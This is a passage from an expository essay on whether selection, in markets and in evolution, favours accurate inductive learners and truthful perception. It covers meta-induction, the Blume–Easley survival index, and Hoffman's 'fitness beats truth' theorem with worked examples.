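The guarantee depends on how many hypotheses the set contains, not on which ones. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The guarantee is equally strong for both sets, even if only one contains a function close to the truth. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that structural risk minimisation, a method that trades fit against simplicity, also depends on a prior choice of model.

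Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a model needs its own justification, which leads back through earlier inferences to Hume's problem. They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. Animals raise a similar difficulty because they inherit their way of learning together with their expectations, and selection acts on the combination. An algorithm with a fixed model is again a learner that works from data alone, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it.

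### Copying whoever has predicted best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz wants a justification that doesn't depend on trusting any particular model. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), he calls Wolpert's theorem a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism and responds with a strategy called meta-induction, which means observing the predictions of other methods and following the methods with the best records. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes this as a refinement of an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who conceded that induction might fail but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does.

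Copying the method with the best record so far can fail, as Schurz acknowledges. Suppose one method is right on odd days and another on even days, and the copier follows the even-day method whenever their scores are level. The copier is wrong on the first day, when the scores are level. On the second day it follows the odd-day method, which now leads, and is wrong again. The scores are then level and the pattern repeats, so the copier is always wrong while each method is right half the time. Schurz's preferred strategy instead averages the methods' predictions, giving more weight to those that have outperformed the strategy so far. It may do slightly worse than the best method it has access to in the short run, but in the long run it does at least as well, whatever the sequence of events.

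Schurz argues that this is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If all sequences count equally, then with probability one every method is right half the time in the long run. The sequences in which meta-induction does better than some rival therefore have a total probability of zero and don't affect the average. But there are uncountably many of them, and they are the only sequences in which intelligent prediction can succeed, so Schurz sees no reason to exclude them in advance.

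Wolpert does not dispute the mathematics, but he says that it compares methods head to head on the same problem, whereas his theorems compare their average results in isolation. Two methods can have equal averages if one does vastly better on a few problems and slightly worse on many. He argues that, on the usual Bayesian account of decisions, a head-to-head comparison is no reason to prefer either method. But he allows that it might have mattered a great deal in the evolution of life, where organisms compete with one another.

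Wolpert also gives a counterexample to the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. Cross-validation tests algorithms on data they were not trained on and chooses the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. In the counterexample, both choose between an algorithm that always predicts the more common label and one that always predicts the rarer label. Except in ties, they make opposite predictions. When every label is the same, anti-cross-validation is always wrong, so by the no-free-lunch theorem it must do better than chance in some other distributions of problems. Cross-validation does worse than chance in those distributions. Schurz replies that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions are available to the meta-inductivist. If the predictions of anti-cross-validation are available, the meta-inductivist will eventually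 do equally well.

That reply preserves the theorem but also shows that the theorem implies little about human assumptions. In a world that rewarded anti-inductive guesses, a meta-inductivist with access to an anti-inductive learner would come to copy it. Meta-induction finds the best available method but does not determine what the available methods are like. Selection is limited in much the same way, since it can only favour learners that already exist.

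### Judging a prior by its reliability

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if beliefs of its kind tend to be true across relevantly similar situations, whether or not the believer can prove it. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor extends this view to priors, arguing that a prior can be justified only if it is accurate enough on average across situations similar to the learner's own. Beddor measures accuracy mainly by the Brier score, which is 1 − (t − c)², where c is the probability someone gives to a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

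Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. Over one rainy day and one sunny day, Beddor's average scores for them are 0.59 and 0.66, so the second person does better. If three days in four are rainy, the averages become 0.79 and 0.51. A prior's score therefore depends on which situations are counted. The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible world, while Beddor averages over worlds like the learner's own. In worlds like ours, someone who becomes less confident that emeralds are green with each green one they see will score badly, and so will someone who expects the next emerald to be grue.

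One objection is that a benevolent demon might arrange a world, and all the worlds near it, to fit someone's absurd priors. Beddor leaves open whether those priors would then be justified, or whether only normal, demon-free conditions should count. A learner also cannot check from the inside which worlds resemble its own. This is a problem for a philosopher trying to answer the sceptic, but selection doesn't require the learner to know that its prior is reliable.

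### A winner in this world

Suppose creatures must guess the values of an unknown function to survive. If their guesses are evenly spread over the possibilities, the survivors do no better than chance on the next value. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version in which each creature carries one function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives only if it returns each day's number unchanged. They show that the survivors beat chance on a new number if functions that simple circuits can compute are more common at the start, because the function that returns every number unchanged is one of them. They think life probably began with a bias of this kind, since molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines.

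Selection therefore requires that the world have regularities linking past cases to future ones, and that the population already contain enough learners whose assumptions suit those regularities. An even average over all worlds removes both conditions. Where both hold, some learners will do better than others and can spread. The theorems allow one learner to outperform the others in our world, even though none can do so in every world.

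Learners that survive selection may still make different assumptions about cases that never arise or that hardly affect who survives. Suppose that A, B and C always have the label 0. The best-fit learner survives, and so does one that answers 0 whatever it sees. They would disagree only after seeing two labels of 1, which never happens in this environment, so selection favors neither.

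## Does competition reward accurate and simple beliefs?

When learners disagree about cases that do arise, and stake wealth or offspring on their predictions, the more accurate ones usually take over. In models of this process, which use relative entropy to measure accuracy, learners with fewer quantities to estimate also have an advantage, though a smaller one.

### Relative entropy

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra log loss that a forecaster suffers from believing one set of probabilities when another is true. If the outcomes have true chances q₁, q₂ and so on, and the forecaster gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

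I(p) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The result is zero if all the forecaster's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise.

Suppose event A happens with probability 0.7 in each round, regardless of earlier rounds, and B happens if A does not. One forecaster always gives A a probability of 0.6, and another always gives it 0.5.

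Believing 0.6: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

Believing 0.5: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.0823

The gap is small, about 0.061 nats a round, but it accumulates because log losses add across rounds. After 100 rounds it is about 6.07 nats, so the forecaster who believes 0.6 has typically given the actual sequence roughly 430 times (e^6.07) as much probability as the other forecaster has.

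### Selection in the form of Bayes' rule

The replicator equation is a standard model of natural selection in a large population. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has fitness fᵢ, meaning its average number of offspring, then its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

where f̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched this equation term by term with Bayes' rule. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found the same correspondence independently.

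| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of type i before selection, xᵢ | Prior probability of hypothesis i, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness of type i, fᵢ | Likelihood, P(E given Hᵢ) |
| Mean fitness, f̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| Share of type i after selection, xᵢ′ | Posterior probability, P(Hᵢ given E) |

For example, if two types start out equally common, and members of the first have three offspring each while members of the second have one, their shares become 3/4 and 1/4. Two equally probable hypotheses would also end up with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 if the evidence were three times as likely under the first as under the second.

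Despite the shared form, not every case of selection is inference. A likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the evidence, whereas fitness is a count of offspring, and a type of beetle need not predict anything. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) connects the two by writing fitness as α(e) × p(e | s), where p(e | s) is the probability that type s assigns to environment e, and α(e) depends only on the environment. Since α(e) multiplies every type's fitness equally, it cancels when we divide by mean fitness.

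A plant that hedges against the weather could meet this condition exactly. Suppose each plant makes 100 seeds, some of which sprout only in wet years and the rest only in dry years. A plant with 60 wet-year seeds has 60 offspring in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, so its fitness is 100 times the probability it in effect assigns to the weather that occurs. If seven years in ten are wet, plants of this type will typically outgrow plants with 50 wet-year seeds by a factor of about 430 in a century. But suppose each animal of some species picks one nesting site, suited to whichever weather it thinks more likely. An animal that gives wet years a probability of 0.6 then behaves exactly like one that gives them 0.9, so selection cannot favour the more accurate animal. More accurate perception does not always bring higher payoffs either.

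*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the correspondence holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population. In a finite population, a good type can die out by chance. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, compare a finite population to a particle filter, a method that approximates Bayesian updating with a random sample of hypotheses. Harper adds that a type's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, while a hypothesis's likelihood never depends on how many people believe its rivals. Bayes' rule is therefore a special case of the replicator equation.

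### Wealth as posterior probability

Economists have often argued that markets work like natural selection. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that businesses that behave like profit maximisers prosper, whatever their reasons, while others lose resources. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast consistently better than average would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to true values. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the models that test this reasoning.

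In the simplest example, traders buy tickets that pay $1 if A happens and tickets that pay $1 if B happens. Each round, every trader consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they give to A and B. Given the trader's beliefs, this division maximises the expected growth rate of their wealth. A trader who wanted to maximise expected winnings instead might put everything on A, and would lose it all the first time B happened.

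Suppose one trader gives A a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, and each splits $100 between A and B in proportion to their beliefs. Together they put $110 on A and $90 on B, and the prices that balance supply and demand are 55 cents for A and 45 cents for B. These prices are the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If A happens, the traders have $109.09 and $90.91, a ratio of 0.6 to 0.5. If B happens, they have $88.89 and $111.11, a ratio of 0.4 to 0.5. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of their wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, just as Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses. Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

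If the true chance of A is 0.7, the trader who believes 0.6 will typically be about 430 times as rich after 100 rounds as the trader who believes 0.5. The trader who believes 0.5 will be ahead only if A happens 55 times or fewer, which has about a one in a thousand chance. A trader who believes 0.7 would do better than either.

| Probability the trader gives to A | Relative entropy, in nats a round | Typical lead of a trader who believes 0.7, after 100 rounds |
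|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0216 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.0282 | 17 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0823 | 3,700 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3389 | 500 trillion to 1 |

The bottom row shows the inverted learner, which after many rounds gives A a probability close to the observed frequency of B. When the chances of A and B stay fixed, an anti-inductive trader like this one loses its money much faster than one who merely guesses badly.

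Competition can produce an inductive price without favouring inductive traders. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, imagines a crowd of traders who each assign A a different probability between 0 and 1 and never revise it. If they start with equal wealth and divide it as above, the price of a ticket on A follows Laplace's rule. The price moves as if traders expected patterns to continue, although all of them ignore the record. Massari compares this crowd with a group of Bayesian traders who learn by Laplace's rule, and finds that neither group drives out the other under logarithmic utility, the case described here. If the traders are less averse to risk than this, the crowd drives out the Bayesians, because its members disagree with the market price and save more to bet against it.

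### The best learner present

Traders also differ in patience. A trader's discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they value consumption in the next round compared with this one, and patient traders save more. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I(p)

They prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption tends to zero. The proof assumes complete markets, where traders can bet on every outcome, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Under those conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

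The index compares traders only with one another. If the market contains only the traders who believe 0.6 and 0.5, and they are equally patient, the price of a ticket on A tends to 60 cents and stays there, although the ticket is worth 70. Suppose a trader who believes 0.7 then arrives with a millionth of the wealth of the trader who believes 0.6. The newcomer gains on that trader by about 0.0216 nats a round and typically takes the lead after about 640 rounds. Selection removes the error quickly once a trader holds the right belief, but it cannot supply that belief. Likewise, in the replicator equation, a type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero.

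*Economy of Minds* (2026) has a similar result for a market of language-model agents that bid for the right to act. Agents that bid more than they can expect to earn go bankrupt, and the surviving bids move towards the value of "the best available specialist".

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds that when traders naively adjust their beliefs towards the market price, the price can become more accurate than any trader's beliefs. This improvement comes from combining the traders' beliefs, whereas selection alone would only choose among them.

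Sometimes no single trader wins. If the true chance is 0.7, beliefs of 0.6 and about 0.789 are equally far from the truth in relative entropy. Two equally patient traders with these beliefs would each hold almost all the wealth at some times and almost none at others, and the price would keep swinging between the two beliefs. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a related failure, reported by Bouchaud and Farmer, in which traders disagree forever and a few bold bettors become extremely rich for a while. The price then follows these rich traders' beliefs, which can differ considerably from both the average belief and the truth.

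### The cost of extra parameters

All the traders in the table have fixed beliefs. Traders who learn can all arrive at the truth, but they lose different amounts while learning. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that complete markets favour Bayesians whose priors include the truth and, among them, those with the smallest parameter spaces.

A parameter is a number that the learner must estimate from data, such as the chance of A. After t rounds, the remaining error in each estimate costs the learner about 1/(2t) nats in the next round. Adding up 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on gives roughly half the natural logarithm of t. A Bayesian with a smooth prior over d parameters therefore falls behind someone who knew the truth from the start by about

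(d/2) × ln t

nats, plus an amount that does not grow with t. Each extra parameter costs about half of ln t.

Massari gives the example of two Bayesian traders who watch independent tosses of a coin. The first estimates a single chance of heads. The second estimates one chance for tosses after heads and another for tosses after tails. Both come to predict correctly, but the second trader uses some of the data to learn that the two chances are equal. The first trader's lead grows roughly as the square root of the number of tosses. With uniform priors, it would typically be about 3 to 1 after 100 tosses and 32 to 1 after 10,000. Selection therefore penalises an unnecessary parameter far more slowly than a false belief, which it penalises by the same amount every round.

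This is a preference for simplicity only in a narrow sense, because it counts parameters and ignores their values. For a Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses, the prior probability of the true hypothesis limits the loss. If the true hypothesis is long and complicated, a Bayesian who favoured it from the start will have an advantage over one who favoured shorter hypotheses. The market therefore rewards Occam's razor only if the truth tends to be simple.

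### Small samples favour small models

Some contests reward confidence before anyone has tested the predictions. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2017) studies an auction for an asset that is worth more to an owner who can predict some quantity well. The bidders are Bayesians who see the same data but base their predictions on different sets of variables. Each bids according to how large they expect their own errors to be. The expected error combines the noise that the bidder's model leaves unexplained with the remaining uncertainty about the model's coefficients.

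Suppose 100 variables all matter, but there are only five data points. A bidder who uses one variable has a single coefficient to estimate and soon feels sure of it, while a bidder who uses all 100 has learned little about most of them and so expects large errors. The bidder with one variable is therefore likely to win, despite having the wrong model. As the data accumulate, both bidders become more certain of their coefficients, but the bidder with one variable has to treat the effects of the other 99 as noise and ends up less confident than the other bidder.

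Montiel Olea and colleagues simulated this with six variables, five of them relevant, and 63 bidders, one for every possible set of variables. When datasets had a single data point, a model with one variable won. Successively larger models won as the datasets grew to 50 points. The true model then won increasingly often, but the model that also included the irrelevant variable still won sometimes. They prove that with enough data, a model that leaves out a relevant variable never wins, but models with irrelevant variables can keep a positive chance of winning however much data there is.

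Blume and Easley's market, by contrast, eventually drives out a Bayesian trader whose model has an unnecessary parameter. The results differ because traders in that market lose money through the errors they make while learning, whereas whoever is most confident at the end wins the auction. A contest like the auction can select for simple models when data are scarce, even if the world is not simple.

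### When accurate traders lose

*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem in Blume and Easley's 2006 paper. The theorem stated a condition that was supposed to guarantee that a trader vanishes when traders learn and differ in patience. The results for fixed beliefs do not depend on it, since they follow directly from the law of large numbers. Massari's later work compares traders by the probability each gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, a finer measure than average relative entropy.

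Patience can outweigh accuracy even where the theory holds. Suppose one trader correctly believes that A has probability 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.90, while another believes the probability is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.99. Their survival indices are −0.105 and −0.092. The trader with the false belief has the higher index and comes to dominate the market, so the price of a ticket on A tends to 50 cents. If total resources grow or shrink without limit, attitudes to risk can also outweigh accuracy.

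In incomplete markets, a trader with wrong beliefs can grow richer than one with accurate beliefs. In an example from Blume and Easley, there is only one asset, and it doubles the money invested in it each period. One trader knows this, and another wrongly believes that it triples the money. Given their preferences, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. They earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods. The accurate trader would profit from betting against the optimist's forecast, but the market offers no way to place that bet.

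Bayesians can also lose to traders who respond too weakly to evidence. Massari (2020), in *On the survival of agents that under-react to information*, studies a trader who works out the Bayesian posterior each round but moves only a fraction α of the way towards it. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.7, and this trader and a Bayesian both consider two hypotheses, 0.6 and 0.8. The Bayesian becomes almost certain of 0.6, which is closer to the truth in relative entropy. The under-reacting trader keeps mixing the two hypotheses, and the mixture predicts better on average. By Massari's condition, this happens here for any α below about 0.94, and the Bayesian then loses all their wealth.

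Relative to the Bayesian, the under-reacting trader can lose only a bounded amount when one of the hypotheses is true, but can gain an unlimited amount when the truth lies between them. If both hypotheses start with a weight of one half and α is also one half, the probability this trader has assigned to the outcomes so far never falls below a quarter of the Bayesian's, whatever the sequence.

### Bayesians against no-regret learners

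A no-regret learner tries to keep its regret small rather than to identify the true chances. Regret here is the difference between how much the learner's log wealth grew and how much it would have grown under the best fixed division of its investments, chosen in hindsight. "No regret" means that the average regret per round tends to zero. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) works out what happens when such learners compete with Bayesians.

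Their main theorem is that a trader survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. Even a trader who knows the true chances has some regret, about half a nat on average with two outcomes, because the best division in hindsight also fits the chance variation in the particular sequence. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth also has bounded regret. A typical no-regret learner has regret that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the learner vanishes in competition with this Bayesian, even though its predictions also become correct.

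If the truth is missing from the Bayesian's list, the Bayesian settles on the nearest hypothesis and loses a fixed amount every round, so any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. One standard no-regret method is equivalent to Bayesian learning with a uniform prior over all possible chances, which for two outcomes is Laplace's rule. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the nearest hypothesis on the Bayesian's list is 0.69. Even if the Bayesian believes 0.69 from the first round, it stays ahead of a learner using Laplace's rule for only about 18,000 rounds on average. Easley and colleagues also show that a Bayesian who makes tiny random errors in weighing new data against old never converges, and so loses to any learner that does.

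A later version, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), considers worlds that change. Suppose a Bayesian with the hypotheses 0.7 and 0.3 spends 1,000 rounds in a world where the chance is 0.7. If the chance then becomes 0.3, the evidence will take about another 1,000 rounds to balance out, and the Bayesian will predict badly for nearly all of that time. Easley and colleagues propose an update rule that stops the weight of any hypothesis from becoming too small, so that the learner can return to it quickly. They also propose a learner that starts as a Bayesian and switches to a no-regret method if the Bayesian predictions fall too far behind.

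Which learner wins therefore depends on whether any competitor's initial hypotheses include the truth. If they do, a narrow prior that contains the truth beats a flexible one. If the truth is more complicated than anyone has imagined, or keeps changing, competition favours learners that commit less firmly to their hypotheses. Neither result requires the winner to reason as people do. Blume and Easley point out that any consistent way of turning past outcomes into forecasts is equivalent to Bayesian updating from some prior, so we can infer little about Bayesians' priors from their survival.

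### Rivals that remove patterns

So far, the chance of A has not depended on what the traders do. But a learner's environment may consist mostly of other learners, as in the simple game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins agree, and the other wins a penny if they differ.

If the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a matcher who expects this to continue can win an average of 20 pennies per 100 rounds by always showing heads. But the opponent can then notice this and win every round by showing tails. A player can avoid being exploited in this way only by choosing at random, with equal chances and independently each round. Every strategy breaks even on average against such a player, so competition has produced the condition that the no-free-lunch theorems assume, in which each outcome is like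 a fair coin toss.

Expecting patterns to break doesn't protect a player who uses a fixed rule, because an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it as Putnam's program does.

The correspondence with Bayes' rule also fails in this game, because each strategy's fitness depends on how common the opposing strategies are. A population of matchers might play against a population of opponents, with each individual always showing heads or always showing tails. While most opponents show heads, matchers who show heads become more common. This favours opponents who show tails, which in turn favours matchers who show tails. Under the continuous form of the replicator equation, the shares keep cycling, so selection never settles on one strategy.

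Something similar happens in financial markets. Suppose a share regularly rises from $100 to $102 on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, raising Thursday's price until the remaining rise no longer covers the cost of trading. The pattern disappears because enough traders expected it to continue. The economist Eugene Fama argued similarly in 1965 that sophisticated traders may prevent bubbles by recognising when a price is starting to rise above a share's real value. The disappearance of the Friday rise doesn't help a trader who expects patterns to break, since that trader loses money while the rise lasts and has nothing to gain once it has gone.

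Trading on A and B removes the profit from knowing a pattern, but the pattern remains, and traders who don't know it still lose money. Once a ticket on A costs 70 cents, a trader who gives A a probability of 0.7 can no longer profit at other traders' expense, while one who gives it 0.5 still loses 0.082 nats a round.

If prices revealed everything informed traders knew, nobody would gain by being informed. Blume and Easley cite a model by Sciubba in which informed traders have to pay for their information and uninformed traders do not vanish. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the replicator equation to model when less rational traders survive, which depends on how the types of trader affect each other's returns and on the different frictions they face. A pattern can therefore last if few traders can detect it or if trading on it costs too much. A new kind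 of learner that can exploit it cheaply will profit until others copy the method.

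## Does survival reward truth or only usefulness?

In a betting market, traders' wealth depends directly on the probabilities they gave to what happened, whereas animals succeed or fail by what they do, and they can often do the right thing while misjudging their surroundings. Dragonflies, for example, find water to lay their eggs in by looking for horizontally polarised light. This works at ponds, but some also lay on oil slicks and shiny tombstones because of it. Different things are useful to different species, so if selection rewards only usefulness, the survivors might see the world in very different ways.

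### When the best amount is in the middle

Accurate perception takes energy and time. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) describes a game in which an animal chooses one of three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. One kind of animal sees the exact amounts. Another sees only green for amounts above a threshold and red for the rest. With the best threshold, about 58, the two-colour animal gets 69.7 units on average if it chooses first. An animal with perfect perception would get 75.5, so perfect perception is a disadvantage if it uses six more units of energy. The extra time it takes may also let the two-colour animal choose first.

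In this game the two-colour animal sees crudely but correctly, since green territories do hold more food than red ones. But the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that selection can also favour perceptions that don't preserve the order of quantities in the world. This can happen when the payoff peaks at a middling amount. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose salinity has eleven equally common levels, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and the frog can see only two colours.

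A frog whose perception preserves the order of salt levels sees levels 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green. When offered one pool of each colour, it does best by choosing red, which gives an average payoff of 11. A frog whose perception is tuned to payoff sees the five middle levels as green and the three at each end as red. It chooses green and gets an average payoff of 17.6. This second frog can't tell the freshest water from the saltiest, because it sees both as red, but it leaves more offspring. Hoffman compares such perception to a computer desktop, where icons help people use files without resembling anything inside the machine.

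### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. The paper compares two strategies for acting on the same sensations. Both use how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to cause each sensation, and what payoff it brings. The Truth strategy finds the most probable state behind each sensation and chooses the sensation whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The Fitness-only strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind each sensation, weighting each state by its probability given that sensation, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

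In their example, an animal must choose by smell between two items of food, one with smell A and the other with smell B. The numbers are as follows.

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Medium | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, food with smell A is rich with probability 1/13, medium with probability 9/13 and poor with probability 3/13. For smell B the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth strategy takes A to be medium food and B to be poor food, so it chooses A. But the average payoff is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, because B is more often the rich food. The Fitness-only strategy chooses B, and its users will drive the others to extinction.

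Fitness-only can never have a lower expected payoff when it has first choice, since it picks the highest expected payoff by definition. The theorem adds an estimate of how often it strictly wins. Over all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that Fitness-only dominates is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of different sensations. This is 0.8 for 11 sensations and 0.98 for 101.

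The estimate depends on treating all payoff functions equally, as the average in the no-free-lunch theorems does. Prakash and colleagues assume no relation between payoffs and probabilities, so the two strategies favour the same sensation only by coincidence. If similar states tend to have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most probable state will usually be a better guide to the average payoff, and the strategies will agree more often.

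The losing strategy also acts on a single best guess and ignores the other possibilities, a handicap unrelated to whether it aims at truth. Fitness-only needs correct probabilities for all three foods, so it uses more information about the world than its rival. The example is a good argument for taking uncertainty into account but a weak one for doing without an accurate picture of the world. Prakash and colleagues explain that they gave both strategies this knowledge so that the two could compete on equal terms. They think perception makes no inferences about the objective world, but the theorem does not test a creature whose perception works that way.

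### What the winner perceives

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that the winners in Hoffman's games do perceive payoffs accurately. When the payoff-tuned frog sees green, the pool is suitable for its eggs. In an exchange on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*), Hoffman replied that payoffs are not features of the objective world, because they would cease to exist if the organism did. Cohen answered that having a hand also depends on the person who has it, yet people can see their hands.

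Cohen also argued that the games cannot determine what a perception is about. His example was the signal "one if by land, two if by sea", in which the number of lanterns shows the enemy's route. How much information the lanterns carry depends on whether all sea routes count as the same. Similarly, the frog's pools at levels 4 and 8 differ in salinity but are equally good for eggs. If the frog sees both as green, it misses a difference only if its perception is about salinity rather than how good the pools are for eggs.

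Cohen is right that a payoff is a fact about the world, but he doesn't show that different creatures will perceive the same facts. A species that bred best in brine would see its own payoffs just as accurately but group the pools differently. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that perceptions need not resemble objects, but expects selection to favour truth about the relations between things, which different creatures might still share. The order of the salinity levels is one such relation, and the payoff-tuned frog does not perceive it.

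### One pair of eyes for many tasks

The frog must also eat, and Berke and colleagues suppose that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Let the payoff for feeding be 20 at level 1, falling by 2 with each level to 0 at level 11. The order-keeping frog feeds in red pools and averages 15. For the payoff-tuned frog, red and green pools both average 10, so its colours don't help it find food.

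| Task | Order-keeping frog | Payoff-tuned frog |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs, best at level 6 | 11 | 17.6 |
| Feeding, best at level 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Laying eggs, after the best level has moved to 9 | 17.6 | 9.2 |

If the frog feeds once for each time it lays, the payoff-tuned frog still leads slightly, 27.6 to 26. If it feeds twice, the order-keeping frog leads 41 to 37.6.

The bottom row shows what happens if the payoffs for laying move up by three levels and both frogs learn which colour is now better. The order-keeping frog switches to green and does well, but the payoff-tuned frog's colours have lost nearly all their value. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, make this argument about sparrows that eat worms. If the worms get smaller, a sparrow whose perception is tuned to the old payoffs will keep seeking the same number of worms. A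 sparrow that perceives sizes and amounts can look for more worms or bigger ones. In their model, the payoff-tuned strategy wins while the environment stays fixed and loses when it changes.

Anderson objected in 2015 that animals regulate their own bodies. An animal that senses only that its salt level is bad does not know whether to seek salt or avoid it.

Berke and colleagues simulated evolution to test the effect of multiple tasks. Each of their 1,000 agents had a fixed rule that assigned one of two colours to each of eleven amounts of a resource. In every generation, the agents made 100 choices, then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. The researchers counted an assignment as veridical if each colour covered a single unbroken range of amounts. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks. With one task, a veridical assignment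 was the most common at the end in 8 per cent of runs, mostly because the payoffs happened to be highest near one end of the scale. The share was 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

This result requires perception to stay the same when the task changes. If the colours the frog sees could change whenever it became hungry, it could have a separate perceptual system tuned to the payoffs of each task. Berke and colleagues defend the assumption with visual illusions, such as two equal lines that still look unequal after someone has measured them, but acknowledge that it is controversial. The result also depends on their choice of tasks, in which payoffs follow a smooth curve, so neighbouring amounts tend to have similar payoffs. If payoffs were scattered at random, keeping amounts in order would bring no advantage, however many tasks there were.

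A recent preprint by Dalla Riva, *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical account of which distinctions selection preserves. For any two states of the world v and w, it defines

σ²(v, w) = the average over all tasks of (f(v) − f(w))²

where f(v) is the payoff of state v in task f. Salinity levels 4 and 8 have the same payoff for laying, so their distance is zero for a frog that only lays eggs. Their payoffs for feeding are 14 and 6, so the distance becomes (0 + 64)/2 = 32 if the frog feeds as often as it lays. Dalla Riva proves that a fixed perceptual system allows perfect estimates of payoffs if and only if it merges only states at distance zero. Laying alone requires the frog to distinguish six groups of levels, while laying and feeding together require it to distinguish all eleven. New tasks can add to the necessary distinctions but never remove any. Under simplified assumptions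 about mutation and population size, selection leads to the best system that mutations can reach.

Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality" because a species keeps the distinctions its tasks require and can lose the others without harm. Hoffman's result is the special case with one task. When an animal has too few sensations for all the distinctions, the frequent and important tasks determine which ones it keeps, so two species with different lives should still see differently. The theory also measures errors in estimating payoffs, but selection acts on choices, so an error that changes no choice doesn't affect fitness.

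The theory is also limited as a guide to inductive assumptions because it concerns which states an animal can tell apart and does not determine which of them the animal treats as similar. Speakers of "green" and "grue" can tell the same emeralds apart and still make different predictions about the next one.

### What selection has built into animals

Experiments on learning show more directly what animals assume. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling published a study of rats that drank sweetened water. Each lick also set off a light and a noise. Some rats then received electric shocks, and others received X-rays or a drug that made them ill. When the experimenters later presented the cues separately, the shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, while the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

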